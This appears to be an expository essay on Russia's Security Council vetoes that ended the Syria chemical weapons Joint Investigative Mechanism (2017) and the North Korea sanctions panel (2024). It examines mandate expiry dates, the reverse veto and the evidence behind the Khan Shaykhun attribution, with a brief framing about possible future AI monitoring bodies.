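# Russia's vetoes of the Syria chemical weapons investigators (2017) and the North Korea sanctions panel (2024), and what they imply for AI monitoring

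## How Security Council monitoring bodies are created and how they expire

The United Nations Security Council is the 15-member organ responsible under the UN Charter for international peace and security. It can appoint bodies of experts to investigate whether states and armed groups obey its decisions. In two cases, Russia ended such a body by voting against its renewal, although a large majority of the Council wanted it to continue. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, closed in November 2017. The Panel of Experts that investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea closed on 30 April 2024.

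No comparable body checks compliance with rules on AI. If the Council ever backed one, the same kind of vote would create it and could end it. Much would then depend on whether its mandate, the Council decision that sets a body's task, powers and duration, included an expiry date.

### The voting rule

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, gives each Security Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour. Decisions on all other matters, which diplomats call substantive, need nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

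Read literally, that phrase requires all five permanent members to vote yes. The Council has never applied it that strictly. Between September 1959 and August 1966 alone, it made about forty-three substantive decisions on which a permanent member abstained, according to *Article 27*, the UN's record of its own practice. A veto is therefore a permanent member's vote against a substantive draft that would otherwise have passed. An abstention is not a veto, nor is a no vote from any of the ten elected members.

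Both drafts had more than the nine votes they needed, but failed because Russia, a permanent member, voted against them. On 24 October 2017 the Council voted on extending the JIM for a year. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* reports that 11 members voted in favour, Bolivia and Russia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Bolivia's vote had the same legal effect as an abstention, so if Russia had abstained, the draft would have passed by 11 to 1. On 28 March 2024 the Council voted on extending the North Korea panel. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that 13 members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote would have defeated the draft even if all 14 other members had supported it.

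Both meetings included procedural votes, which Russia could not veto. In October 2017 it moved to adjourn until 7 November so that members could read the JIM's next report before deciding. The motion failed, with four members in favour, eight against and three abstaining, so the Council went on to vote on the renewal, which Russia vetoed. In March 2024 Russia asked for a vote on the agenda, which passed unanimously. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) links that request to an unrelated grievance: other members had just declined to hold a meeting on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, and Russia responded by demanding agenda votes at the next four meetings.

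The Security Council once created an investigative body by procedural vote, which is not subject to the veto. On 7 September 1959, when it had eleven members, it voted 10 to 1, with the Soviet Union opposed, to set up a sub-committee to examine statements about Laos, receive documents and make inquiries. Both sides relied on the statement in which the great powers had explained the voting rule at San Francisco in 1945. Supporters of the sub-committee cited its second paragraph, which treats setting up subsidiary bodies as procedural. The opposing argument relied on the fourth paragraph, under which a decision to investigate requires the agreement of all the permanent members. The Soviet Union demanded a preliminary vote on whether the question was procedural, lost it by 10 to 1, and then called the resolution illegal.

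The case is of limited help to anyone designing a monitor today. The sub-committee's defenders described it as part of the Council itself, whose work would affect only Council members. That description does not fit outside experts who can call on every state to cooperate. The Council treated the renewals of both the JIM and the North Korea panel as substantive.

The veto rule is unlikely to change. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that the great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. Changing it would require a Charter amendment ratified by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. By the end of 2025, those five had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them and the United States cast 94, so the risk of a veto does not come only from Russia.

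### Monitoring, attribution and enforcement

Article 29 of the Charter allows the Council to establish whatever subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. Most of its investigators work for sanctions committees, which oversee particular sets of sanctions. In *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, Kapoor (2024) counted nine expert bodies serving ten of the 14 committees active in June 2024. The Council typically decides each body's tasks, size and duration. The UN hires the experts as consultants rather than staff to protect their independence.

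The Council allows such bodies to monitor and to attribute responsibility, but it has kept enforcement for itself.

Monitoring means checking whether states comply with a rule and reporting breaches. The UN Security Council gave the North Korea panel this task in paragraph 26 of *Resolution 1874* (2009). It told the panel to gather, examine and analyse information on how states were carrying out the sanctions, "in particular incidents of non-compliance", and to recommend improvements.

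The JIM was created for attribution, which means finding who carried out an act rather than whether it happened. Another team, the Fact-Finding Mission, was already establishing whether chemical weapons had killed or injured people in Syria, but it had no authority to say who had used them, as the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235* (2015) noted. Paragraph 5 of the resolution therefore called for a mechanism to identify, as far as feasible, the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" involved as perpetrators, organisers or sponsors.

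Resolution 2235 gave the JIM no enforcement power, meaning it could not impose consequences. The resolution only repeated the Council's earlier decision to impose measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, the chapter on coercive action, if anyone broke the ban on chemical weapons in Syria. Even if the JIM named a government as responsible, actual measures would still have required another substantive vote, which a permanent member could veto.

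Monitoring often involves attribution, because an expert who documents an illegal arms shipment will usually have to say where it came from and who received it. After the 2024 veto, the US representative argued that Russia had acted because the panel had begun in the previous year to report Russia's own violations. Russia's representative said that the panel published biased information and that Western states used it to spread unfounded insinuations against Russia. The two representatives disagreed about the quality of the findings, but both described a dispute over findings that implicated Russia.

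### What happens if the Council does nothing

Renewing a body and abolishing one both require nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. A body with an expiry date closes if the vote to renew it fails, while a body without one continues unless the Council votes to abolish it.

Once the Council has adopted a measure with no end date, any permanent member can block its termination. The law professor David Caron called this the "reverse veto". *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) discusses the idea. If the measure has an expiry date, a permanent member that opposes it can block its renewal instead.

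| | Mandate with an expiry date | Mandate without one |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council adopts nothing | The body closes | The body continues |
| Vote needed to change that outcome | Nine in favour of renewal, no permanent member against | Nine in favour of ending it, no permanent member against |
| Who can defeat that vote | One permanent member, or any seven members who withhold a yes | One permanent member, or any seven members who withhold a yes |
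| Whom the rule favours | Those who want the body gone | Those who want the body kept |

In paragraph 14 of resolution 2235, the UN Security Council established the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) "for a period of one year with a possibility of future extension". The Council could extend the mandate if it thought this necessary, but without a new vote the mandate would expire.

The North Korea sanctions had no end date, but the panel that monitored them needed a new vote every year. Both arrangements go back to resolution 1874. Paragraph 26 created the panel "for an initial period of one year". Paragraph 32, which dealt with the sanctions, contains no date. In it, the Security Council promised to keep North Korea's actions under continuous review and to strengthen, suspend or lift the measures in light of its compliance. The Council repeated that formula in paragraph 28 of resolution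 2397, in December 2017. When the 2024 vote to renew the panel failed, the panel ended but the sanctions stayed in force. The veto also left intact the mandate of the 1718 Committee, the committee of all 15 Council members that oversees the sanctions, as Switzerland's representative pointed out.

With the same members holding the same preferences, both bodies would have survived if the Council had needed a vote to end them rather than to renew them. If resolution 1874 had created the North Korea panel without an end date, there would have been no renewal for Russia to veto on 28 March 2024. Russia would have had to propose a resolution abolishing the panel and win nine votes for it. Only Russia and China declined to support the panel that day, so even with both in favour the draft would have fallen seven votes short, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States could also have vetoed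 it. In October 2017, four members declined to support renewing the JIM, so a draft abolishing it would have fallen five votes short. Even four overstates the support for abolition, because Bolivia and Kazakhstan both said that they did not oppose renewal as such.

Governments on both sides understood this. South Korea's representative said Russia had asked, as a condition of renewing the panel, for a one-year expiry date on the entire sanctions regime. That would have moved the sanctions into the first column of the table, where one veto could block their renewal each spring. The US draft, issued by the UN Security Council as *United States of America* (2024), instead offered a review of the sanctions by 30 April 2025. This was a much smaller concession, because the sanctions would stay unchanged if members disagreed at the review.

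### Renewal in ordinary years

When Security Council members cannot agree on changes to a mandate, they often adopt a technical rollover, which extends it unchanged. The North Korea panel's 2023 renewal came close to one. Security Council Report (2023), an organisation that follows the Council's work, found the draft identical to the previous year's apart from dates, document numbers and a reference to a new humanitarian exemption. The negotiations were still contentious, and the drafters left out additions that several members had proposed and others had rejected. The Council voted unanimously to renew the panel (United Nations, 2023) for what turned out to be its last year.

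A unanimous rollover is thus weak evidence that a body is safe, because members may only have put off a disagreement for twelve months.

An expiry date can disrupt a monitoring body's work even when its mandate is renewed. The JIM's first extension came late, in 2016. A year later, Uruguay's representative recalled that six months had passed before the mechanism was working again, and that many experienced staff had left in the meantime. He said investigators need to know whether they will still have jobs in a month. Russia's representative replied that sympathy for the staff was not the Council's concern. That may be right as a matter of procedure, but a body that loses specialists at every deadline will do worse work, which its critics can then cite against it.

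### Why states accept expiry dates

Galbraith argues that supporters of a monitor may accept an expiry date to win the founding vote. A permanent member with doubts about a proposal knows that if it lets the text through, it may never be able to undo it. After the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, the United States could use its reverse veto to keep the sanctions on Iraq from being eased. A doubtful member may therefore block an open-ended proposal at the outset, but an expiry date makes it easier for that member to vote yes or abstain.

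Expiry dates also give each permanent member leverage, because people who want their mandate renewed have reason to listen to its concerns. Galbraith counts this as a check on bodies that might misuse or exceed their authority. Regular renewal forces a review. In 2001, for example, the Council limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year and indicated that an extension would depend partly on Liberia's compliance. Each deadline also lets members ask whether the work still justifies its cost, which matters more now that the UN is in the financial crisis that Security Council Report describes.

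These are good reasons when the worry is that an agent will overstep its instructions. They apply less well to an investigator, because the member with the leverage may be the subject of the investigation or the subject's close ally. Investigators can improve their methods if that member objects to them, but they can satisfy an objection to their conclusion only by not reaching it.

The founders of the JIM and the panel were not necessarily wrong to include expiry dates. Nobody can show that Russia or China would have accepted a permanent mandate for either body, and the JIM's two years of work and the panel's nearly fifteen were better than no monitoring at all. A permanent mandate would not have guaranteed useful work. Kapoor lists patchy cooperation and undue interference by member states among the problems facing these expert bodies, and a hostile government can cause both without casting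 a vote.

Besides setting a fixed end date or none, the Council can let a named actor end a measure early, through a clause that Galbraith calls a trigger termination. Negotiators can adjust who may invoke the clause, what standard they must apply, and how long the measure lasts afterwards. The 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme let individual states invoke it. Caron had earlier proposed requiring a special majority of the Council, with no veto, so that a measure could end when most members had turned against it but not when only one had. Galbraith also favours a higher threshold than the Iran resolution's in most cases. Caron's version looks more attractive for a monitoring body because it gives doubtful states an exit that no single member controls. It is much less clear whether a permanent member would accept it in place of an annual veto, and the Council had almost never used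 trigger terminations before 2015.

### The chemical weapons treaty

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, exists under a treaty rather than a Security Council mandate, so no Council vote can close it. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention under a Director-General and an Executive Council of member states. The convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. In October 2017, France's representative said 192 states had committed to it, and Syria was one of them.

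The Fact-Finding Mission in Syria was an OPCW team. The JIM was a joint OPCW-UN body, but its authority came from the Security Council alone. It could investigate an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that a chemical had been used, or had probably been used, as a weapon, and only while the Council kept extending its mandate.

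## The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, 2013 to October 2017

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during a civil war, under a framework that Russia and the United States had negotiated. Hart, in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the convention's drafters had not expected a state to join in such conditions. Its rules assume that a government controls its own territory, but much of Syria was unsafe, and it was often unclear who held it. The OPCW and the Security Council therefore set up ad hoc bodies in place of the inspections that the convention provides for.

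One of these, the Fact-Finding Mission, began work in 2014. It soon concluded with high confidence that somebody had used chlorine as a weapon, "systematically and repeatedly", in the northern villages of Talmenes, Al-Tamanah and Kafr Zita. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) reproduces that conclusion. The Mission had no authority to say who was responsible. Chlorine is a common disinfectant and water purifier that every side in the war could obtain, so its use did little to identify the attacker.

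### Resolution 2235

Russia and the United States closed this gap together, and neither disowned the project when they later disagreed about its results. At the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017), on 7 November, France's representative recalled that the two countries had jointly proposed the JIM so that the Council could establish the truth despite its political disagreements. Russia's representative agreed that they had created it together, to fill a large gap in the available tools and to deter further attacks. His example of what those tools had failed to cover was chemical terrorism. The text Russia voted for also covered governments, so the two sponsors may have had different culprits in mind from the start.

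The UN Security Council adopted resolution 2235 unanimously on 7 August 2015, but this did not immediately create a working body. The Council gave the Secretary-General 20 days to propose terms of reference, subject to its approval, so members had a second chance to shape the details. He sent his proposals on 27 August. Members asked for clarification, and he answered in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 September 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015), promising among other things to consult Syria quickly about the mission's legal status there. The Council approved the proposals the next day.

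The JIM formally had wide access. The resolution obliged the Syrian government and all other parties in the country to give it access to any location, person or material that it had reasonable grounds to think relevant, even in areas the government did not control.

Its choice of cases was much narrower, because it could investigate only attacks on which the Fact-Finding Mission had already made a finding. *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, points out that this requirement excluded the large sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013, which a separate UN investigation had confirmed.

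### How the JIM worked

A three-member Leadership Panel ran the JIM and reached its conclusions by consensus. Virginia Gamba of Argentina was its first head, with Adrian Neritani of Albania as her deputy for political matters and Eberhard Schanze of Germany as her deputy for investigations. A UN summary, *Fact Sheet OPCW* (2018), lists a supporting staff of 23 in New York, The Hague and Damascus. The regular UN budget paid only salaries, and voluntary contributions covered material and technical needs.

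The panel found no precedent for an investigation into who had used chemical weapons, so it had to write its own procedure (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, *First report*, February 2016).

The JIM started each case from the Fact-Finding Mission's files, which it accepted "as is", without reviewing the Mission's sources or methods. This saved time, but any weakness in the Mission's evidence carried over into the JIM's. In the first phase, the investigators sorted the confirmed incidents by severity, type of munition and amount of information available, and chose nine. In the second phase, they wrote a plan for each case that set out rival scenarios, including those governments had put forward, and looked for evidence for or against each. They tried to establish the time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, how it was delivered, the damage and the medical effects.

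The JIM could not compel anyone to help, including Syria, which had a legal duty to cooperate. In 2016 it repeatedly asked the Syrian government for flight logs and situation reports, but the government did not provide them. Witnesses came forward voluntarily and without payment, and the JIM had no means of protecting them afterwards. It wrote to 28 states for information and received material on specific cases from 14.

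Investigators then looked for independent confirmation of their evidence. They watched for circular reporting, in which several accounts appear to support one another but all trace back to a single source. Outside forensic and defence institutes checked whether the important videos and photographs had been altered, and when and where they were taken.

Finally the panel weighed each file. In its first report it had defined three levels of evidence:

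- overwhelming evidence, meaning "highly convincing evidence to support a finding";
- substantial evidence, meaning "very solid evidence to support a finding";
- sufficient evidence, meaning evidence "of a credible and reliable nature" for a finding that a party was involved.

If a case fell short of the third level, the panel reported that the evidence was insufficient. The definitions give no probabilities for the levels, and "very solid" is hard to distinguish from "highly convincing". The lowest level was enough to name a government, and the panel claimed only that level in both of its 2017 cases.

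The JIM reported its findings to the Security Council. It was not a court and could not determine criminal liability, although the panel committed to letting anyone it might name comment first, if appropriate.

The JIM's one-year mandate began on 24 September 2015, when the Secretary-General completed the panel. The JIM needed seven weeks to recruit staff and find secure offices, and then spent the winter reviewing the Mission's files. It began investigating individual cases on 1 March 2016, with less than seven months left.

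### Six attributions

Eight of the nine cases involved chlorine and one involved sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. By August 2016 the panel had reached a conclusion in three cases and was close to one in three more. It recommended no further work on the remaining three.

The JIM's investigation of the attack on Sarmin on 16 March 2015 shows how it reasoned. A device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas that killed the family of six inside. Experts found that the damage fitted a heavy object falling from a great height rather than an explosion, and witnesses described a helicopter. The Syrian government said its forces had not flown that day but supplied no records, and the JIM had other information that they had flown.

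The government had abandoned 15 helicopters, nine of them apparently in working order, at an airbase it lost during the war, so the JIM also had to consider whether someone else had been flying. It found no evidence that opposition groups had operated helicopters at the relevant times and places. It added that helicopters need specialist maintenance and that Syrian air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed one flown by the opposition. This is an argument by elimination, and flight logs would have been better evidence, but the government had them.

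The JIM also scrutinized the evidence the opposition gave it. It found that some videos showed other places or ordinary explosions, and that people appeared to have planted munition remnants at some of the alleged impact sites. For the attack on Kafr Zita on 11 April 2014, it could not confirm any of the five reported impact sites and did not name a perpetrator.

The JIM returned to the three nearly complete cases in its fourth report, issued that October (United Nations, 2016). Hart lists one of them, Qmenas, among the JIM's six attributions.

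| Place | Date of attack | Chemical | Party the JIM named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh | 15 and 16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

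Naming the Syrian government had no immediate consequence in the Council. On 28 February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions on Syria based on the 2016 findings.

### The lost months of 2016 and 2017

The Council renewed the JIM on 17 November 2016, in resolution 2319, nearly eight weeks after its first year had ended. At the November 2017 meeting, the US representative said nearly six months of work had been lost, and Uruguay's representative again spoke of six lost months. The dates roughly support these estimates. The Secretary-General announced a new Leadership Panel on 27 April 2017, and its head, the Guatemalan diplomat Edmond Mulet, started work on 1 May. The other members were Judy Cheng-Hopkins of Malaysia and Stefan Mogl of Switzerland.

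The gap's effect on the findings is less clear. Even a fully staffed JIM could not have started much sooner on Umm Hawsh or Khan Shaykhun, because it had to wait for the Fact-Finding Mission, which reported on the first in May 2017 and on the second at the end of June. But it could have spent the winter on the cases it had left nearly complete. It never attributed responsibility for two of these, Binnish and the Kafr Zita attack of 18 April 2014.

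The renewal also shifted the mandate's emphasis by encouraging the JIM to consult UN counter-terrorism bodies and to ask neighbouring states about armed groups with chemical weapons. Russia later complained that the JIM had done nothing about this. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), the JIM did consult those bodies, and it passed to the OPCW 15 allegations about armed groups that it had received since late June.

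### Khan Shaykhun

Khan Shaykhun is a town of about 16,000 people in north-western Syria. In April 2017 a coalition of armed groups had a strong presence there. The coalition's main component was the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation. On the morning of 4 April, the nerve agent sarin killed about 100 people there and poisoned about 200 others who survived. The JIM could not verify the exact totals. Hart gives the Fact-Finding Mission's count as at least 86 dead.

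Governments took sides long before the JIM received the case, so whatever it found would embarrass a permanent member of the Security Council. On 7 April the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, from which it said the attack had been launched. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the attack.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism published its report on 26 October, less than four months after the Fact-Finding Mission's report and two days after Russia vetoed the first attempt to renew the Mechanism's mandate. Mulet told the Council that, for Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh together, his team reviewed 2,247 photographs, 1,284 video files, 120 audio files and 639 documents. It also interviewed more than 30 witnesses whom the Fact-Finding Mission had not. Twelve states supplied information, including Syria, which Mulet said had cooperated fully.

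The JIM began with eight scenarios for Khan Shaykhun, and most of its evidence concerned three of them. An aircraft might have dropped a chemical bomb, someone might have set off a container of sarin on the ground to blame the government, or a conventional air strike might have hit a store of toxic chemicals.

The third scenario was soon ruled out. One suspected store was a house that appeared to have been hit by an air strike, but samples the Syrian government itself had taken there contained no sarin. Another, a supposed ammunition depot on the edge of town, was a building that rescue workers used as a medical site, and they had treated victims there that morning.

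#### The aircraft

Two witnesses filmed columns of smoke over the town from different angles. Forensic institutes found the videos authentic, placed them between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m. and heard an aircraft on both. None of the smoke came from the site of the sarin release, so the videos are evidence of an air raid at the time of the release but not of a chemical bomb.

The Syrian government had said publicly that it bombed the town with conventional weapons around noon. An air force representative later told the JIM that Syrian aircraft had not attacked the town that day. The logbooks from Shayrat recorded two missions at about the time of the attack, against targets 8 and 18 km away. One of the pilots, who flew a Sukhoi Su-22, said he had come no closer to Khan Shaykhun than 7 to 9 km. The other pilot was missing in action. A flight map that the JIM obtained showed an aircraft coming within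 about 5 km of the town. A weapons expert advised that a bomb could reach the town from these distances, depending on altitude, speed and flight path.

#### The crater

The sarin came from a hole in a road in the north of the town, about 1.5 metres across and 0.5 metres deep. The hole does not appear on satellite images from the day before. Three institutes and two independent explosives experts studied pictures of it and found surprisingly little blast damage; a metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. They estimated that a device on the road surface would have needed the equivalent of 10 kg of TNT to make such a crater, and that this would have done far more damage to the surroundings.

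They concluded that a heavy object had hit the road at high speed, most likely an aerial bomb with a small explosive charge and a liquid filling. They thought other causes unlikely but did not exclude them completely. Photographs also showed a filler cap in the crater. The JIM understood the cap's design to be unique to Syrian chemical bombs.

#### The sarin

The chemical evidence is the strongest part of the case. The attack on Khan Shaykhun used binary sarin, which is made by combining a precursor called DF (methylphosphonyl difluoride) with an alcohol. Impurities from each production step carry over into the next, so the finished sarin retains traces of its ingredients. The OPCW kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the country's declared stockpile in 2014. The JIM had a laboratory compare five of them with samples from in and around the crater.

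All of them contained an impurity known as PF6. In laboratory tests, PF6 formed when DF was made with hydrogen fluoride, but not when it was made with another common ingredient. Long storage did not produce PF6, and distillation did not remove it. Hydrogen fluoride is a dangerous gas, so its use suggests that the DF was made in a chemical plant rather than an improvised workshop. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. Sarin made from DF with that impurity contains two further groups of by-products, and the samples from Khan Shaykhun contained both.

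The JIM concluded that the DF used to make the sarin had very likely come from Syria. It added that this finding did not establish who released the sarin.

#### What remained unknown

Mulet called the case a puzzle with pieces missing. The JIM could not establish what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb, whether the aircraft had taken off from Shayrat, or how much sarin the attackers had used. It did not identify anyone in the Syrian government as having ordered or carried out the attack.

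The panel was nevertheless "confident" that Syria was responsible, because it considered the evidence as a whole. Each piece alone is compatible with Syria's innocence, since a thief could have stolen the precursor and an aircraft could have been nearby for another reason. An innocent explanation for all the evidence is much harder to find. Anyone staging the attack would have needed sarin made with Syrian DF and a way to imitate the impact of a heavy bomb, and would have had to act during, or very close to, a real air raid.

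### The objections

Russia's representative asked Mulet a long series of questions on 7 November, and Syria's representative added his own. The UN Security Council's record of the meeting contains no reply, so the JIM's answers are those already in its report and in Mulet's opening briefing.

Both governments complained that the JIM had never gone to Khan Shaykhun. Russia's representative said that a court would find such an investigation absurd, and that UN security officials had already agreed on access with the groups holding the area. Mulet had already explained that those same officials warned of shelling and air strikes, and of risks that would remain even with such an agreement. The panel had also noted that the crater was by then full of concrete, and that a visit could endanger witnesses. It acknowledged that a visit would have been valuable. But by July, when the JIM took over the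 case, the most important part of the site was gone, and a visit would probably have added little. The JIM had not visited Umm Hawsh either, and neither Russia nor Syria disputed its finding on that case in any detail.

The objection about Shayrat airbase was stronger. A technical team from the JIM did visit the base in October 2017, but it took no samples. Mulet explained that the base covers about 10 square kilometres, and that after a single chemical bomb there would be little chance of finding a trace without knowing where to look. Russia's representative answered that the experts had been ready and equipped to try. The team was already there, and a positive result would have filled the largest gap in the case, even though a negative one would have meant almost nothing.

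Another complaint was about the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has held a piece of evidence. Investigators had not collected the samples at the site themselves, and Russia's representative argued that the samples could have come from anywhere. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism partly agreed. It did not know who had recovered the munition remnants, and it wrote that this reduced their value as proof. The objection is weaker for the sarin, because the Syrian government and non-governmental organisations both supplied samples, and the same chemical markers appeared in both sets. Hart adds that the Fact-Finding Mission interviewed people who tested positive for sarin, and that DNA tests linked them to samples others had collected in the town.

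Russia's representative then questioned the markers, suggesting that someone could have followed the known Syrian recipe to frame the government. Mulet had said the mixture would be very hard to copy, even for someone who knew its exact composition. Britain's representative invited Mulet to explain how hard, but the record contains no answer. Syria's representative argued both that any specialised Western laboratory could make such DF and that only Syrian scientists could. He suggested that the Americans, who had destroyed the stockpile at sea, might have kept some.

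The best technical objection came from Russian specialists, who had calculated that an Su-22 on the recorded track, which ran parallel to the town, could not have hit it with an unguided bomb. The JIM's published answer is the one sentence from its weapons expert about altitude, speed and route, without any calculation. This weakens the case against that flight more than it weakens the overall finding, since the panel had not claimed to know which aircraft was responsible.

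Russia's representative suggested that the attack might have been staged. He pointed to people standing around the crater without proper protection and to photographs of children with dilated pupils, when sarin makes pupils shrink. He also said the crater was rectangular, as a ground explosion would leave it, whereas the JIM's expert had found it fairly round. Syria's representative asked why an army that was winning would use sarin at all.

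The JIM had investigated staging as a separate scenario. One witness gave it some support, having reported waking to explosions at about 7 a.m. and seeing no aircraft until 11. Nobody reported seeing anyone place a device, and Mulet told the Council that his team had found nothing to prove a staged attack. The panel declined to speculate on motive and did not address the children's pupils in its report.

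The hospital records were the weakest part of the JIM's evidence. It had the files of 247 patients and counted 57 who were recorded as admitted before the attack. Other files placed patients in a hospital 125 km away at 7 a.m., which is hardly possible so soon after the attack. Some of the 57 may have been admitted after the attack, because the JIM counted admissions at 6.40 as too early although it dated the release of sarin to between 6.30 and 7. The JIM did not investigate the discrepancies and wrote that it could not tell whether they came from staging or from poor record-keeping in the chaos. Russia's representative replied that nearly one patient in four was too many to explain by carelessness.

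The panel also disclosed that some of the filmed first aid made no medical sense, and said that people might have exaggerated the scene for the media. One patient's blood tested negative for sarin while the urine tested positive, a combination that medical experts called impossible. The JIM attributed this result to contamination during sampling, but Syria's representative wrongly said that the JIM had treated it as proof of sarin.

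None of these irregularities explains how so many people were poisoned with sarin. They do show that there was more to investigate if the team had more time, and several governments without a close ally to defend agreed. Kazakhstan's representative was not fully convinced that the Syrian air force had dropped the bomb. Ethiopia's representative praised the panel's integrity and acknowledged the time pressure on it, but called the findings a work in progress. Both wanted the Council to renew the JIM so that it could continue its work. The JIM also had a new case to investigate. On 2 November, the Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that someone had more than likely used sarin in the town of Ltamenah on 30 March, five days before Khan Shaykhun.

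## The three vetoes of October and November 2017

The JIM could investigate the Ltamenah attack only if the Security Council extended its mandate, which ran until 17 November 2017. Between 24 October and that date, the Council voted on four drafts that would have extended the mandate and adopted none. Russia vetoed three, and the fourth, which Russia and China had written, failed because too few members supported it.

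| Date | Draft from | Extension | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | United States | One year | 11 | Bolivia, Russia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | United States and six others | One year | 11 | Bolivia, Russia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | Russia and China, tabled by Bolivia | One year | 4 (Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan, Russia) | France, Italy, Sweden, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States, Uruguay | Egypt, Ethiopia, Japan, Senegal |
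| 17 November | Japan | 30 days | 12 | Bolivia, Russia | China |

### Voting before the report

The October draft would have renewed the JIM's mandate unchanged, so the argument was mostly about timing. The JIM was due to publish its report on Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh two days later. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, Russia's representative wanted the Council to read and discuss the report before deciding on an extension. He pointed out that the JIM would continue working whatever the Council decided that day. The US representative wanted an immediate renewal so that the work would not be interrupted. Britain's representative objected to linking the mandate to the report, which he called politicisation.

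Russia proposed a two-week delay, which would have left ten days before the mandate expired. The JIM had already lost months in 2016 and 2017, so its staff had good reason to dislike even a short delay. Still, the delay would have been worth accepting in exchange for a renewal that Russia was willing to support.

The order of events also mattered because it can affect the pressure on investigators. On 24 October, members could judge how the JIM worked and whether Syria still needed it, but they did not officially know whom it would name. Two weeks later, they would know. Investigators whose mandate comes up for a vote just after they publish know that an unwelcome finding may end it. An early vote removes that pressure, at least until the next renewal.

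On the other hand, a report is the best evidence of how an investigator works. If members always have to renew a mandate before they see the latest results, the regular review that an expiry date is supposed to provide means little. But the Council had the JIM's earlier reports, and it could have renewed the mandate in October and taken up any new faults in November. Ethiopia's representative took roughly that approach, voting for the draft but warning that his vote did not endorse the report in advance.

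Russia's representative promised to accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt, whoever was to blame. The JIM was never likely to meet that standard, since its own levels of evidence were lower. Those levels were already public when Russia voted to renew the JIM's mandate in 2016.

Bolivia's representative asked why anyone would call a vote knowing it would end in a veto. Russia's representative described the meeting as a spectacle meant to embarrass his country, and noted that some delegations had brought prepared statements about the veto. The sponsors may well have wanted Russia's veto on record before the report came out, but the decision to cast it was Russia's.

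### What each side wanted

According to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2017), a briefing on the negotiations, Russia objected in a letter on 31 October that the JIM had not visited the sites, observed the chain of custody or used every available method, and that it had relied on questionable sources. On 2 November Russia and the United States circulated competing drafts.

The United States and Russia began with very different drafts. The United States proposed a 24-month extension and wanted the Council to declare the JIM's evidence on Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh sufficient, credible and reliable. Russia at first offered six months. It also wanted a re-evaluation of the conclusions the JIM reached in 2016.

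Both governments then made concessions. The US-led text, issued as the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017), had seven sponsors and would have extended the JIM's mandate by 12 months. It only took note of the JIM's reports, whereas the first version had expressed grave concern at them. The sponsors added that Syria had suggested visits to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat airbase, and that the JIM had been to Shayrat. They stressed high methodological standards and encouraged the JIM to exchange information about armed groups with UN counter-terrorism bodies. They also took from Russia's draft a line encouraging the JIM to tell the Council when it could not safely reach a site.

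Russia circulated its revised draft, which gave the JIM a one-year term, on 14 November. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017), the draft would have had the Council welcome the Syrian government's "full and profound cooperation" and regret the lack of site visits and of a full chain of custody. It would also have asked the JIM to send teams to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat, and to report every three months on the use of chemical weapons by non-state groups. Russia's representative told the Council on 16 November that he had also narrowed the re-evaluation of the 2016 findings to one case, Sarmin. He said he found it unbelievable that a barrel bomb dropped from a great height could have fallen into a ventilation shaft of about its own width.

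The main disagreement was over who would decide how to investigate. The US-led text would have let the JIM and the Fact-Finding Mission choose their own methods and visit a site if they judged that the facts justified it. To make visits easier, the sponsors called on all parties to pause fighting in the areas concerned. Under the Russian text, the Council would have directed the JIM to work at the scene of each attack.

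In the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), the record of the 16 November meeting, Russia's representative also proposed that if investigators could not reach a site, the JIM should retain its results and the Mission's remote findings until a full investigation became possible. This would have been the most important change, because access to a site in Syria depended on who held the ground and who was shelling it. Any party to the war, whether the government or Islamic State, could have delayed a finding against itself by keeping the site dangerous.

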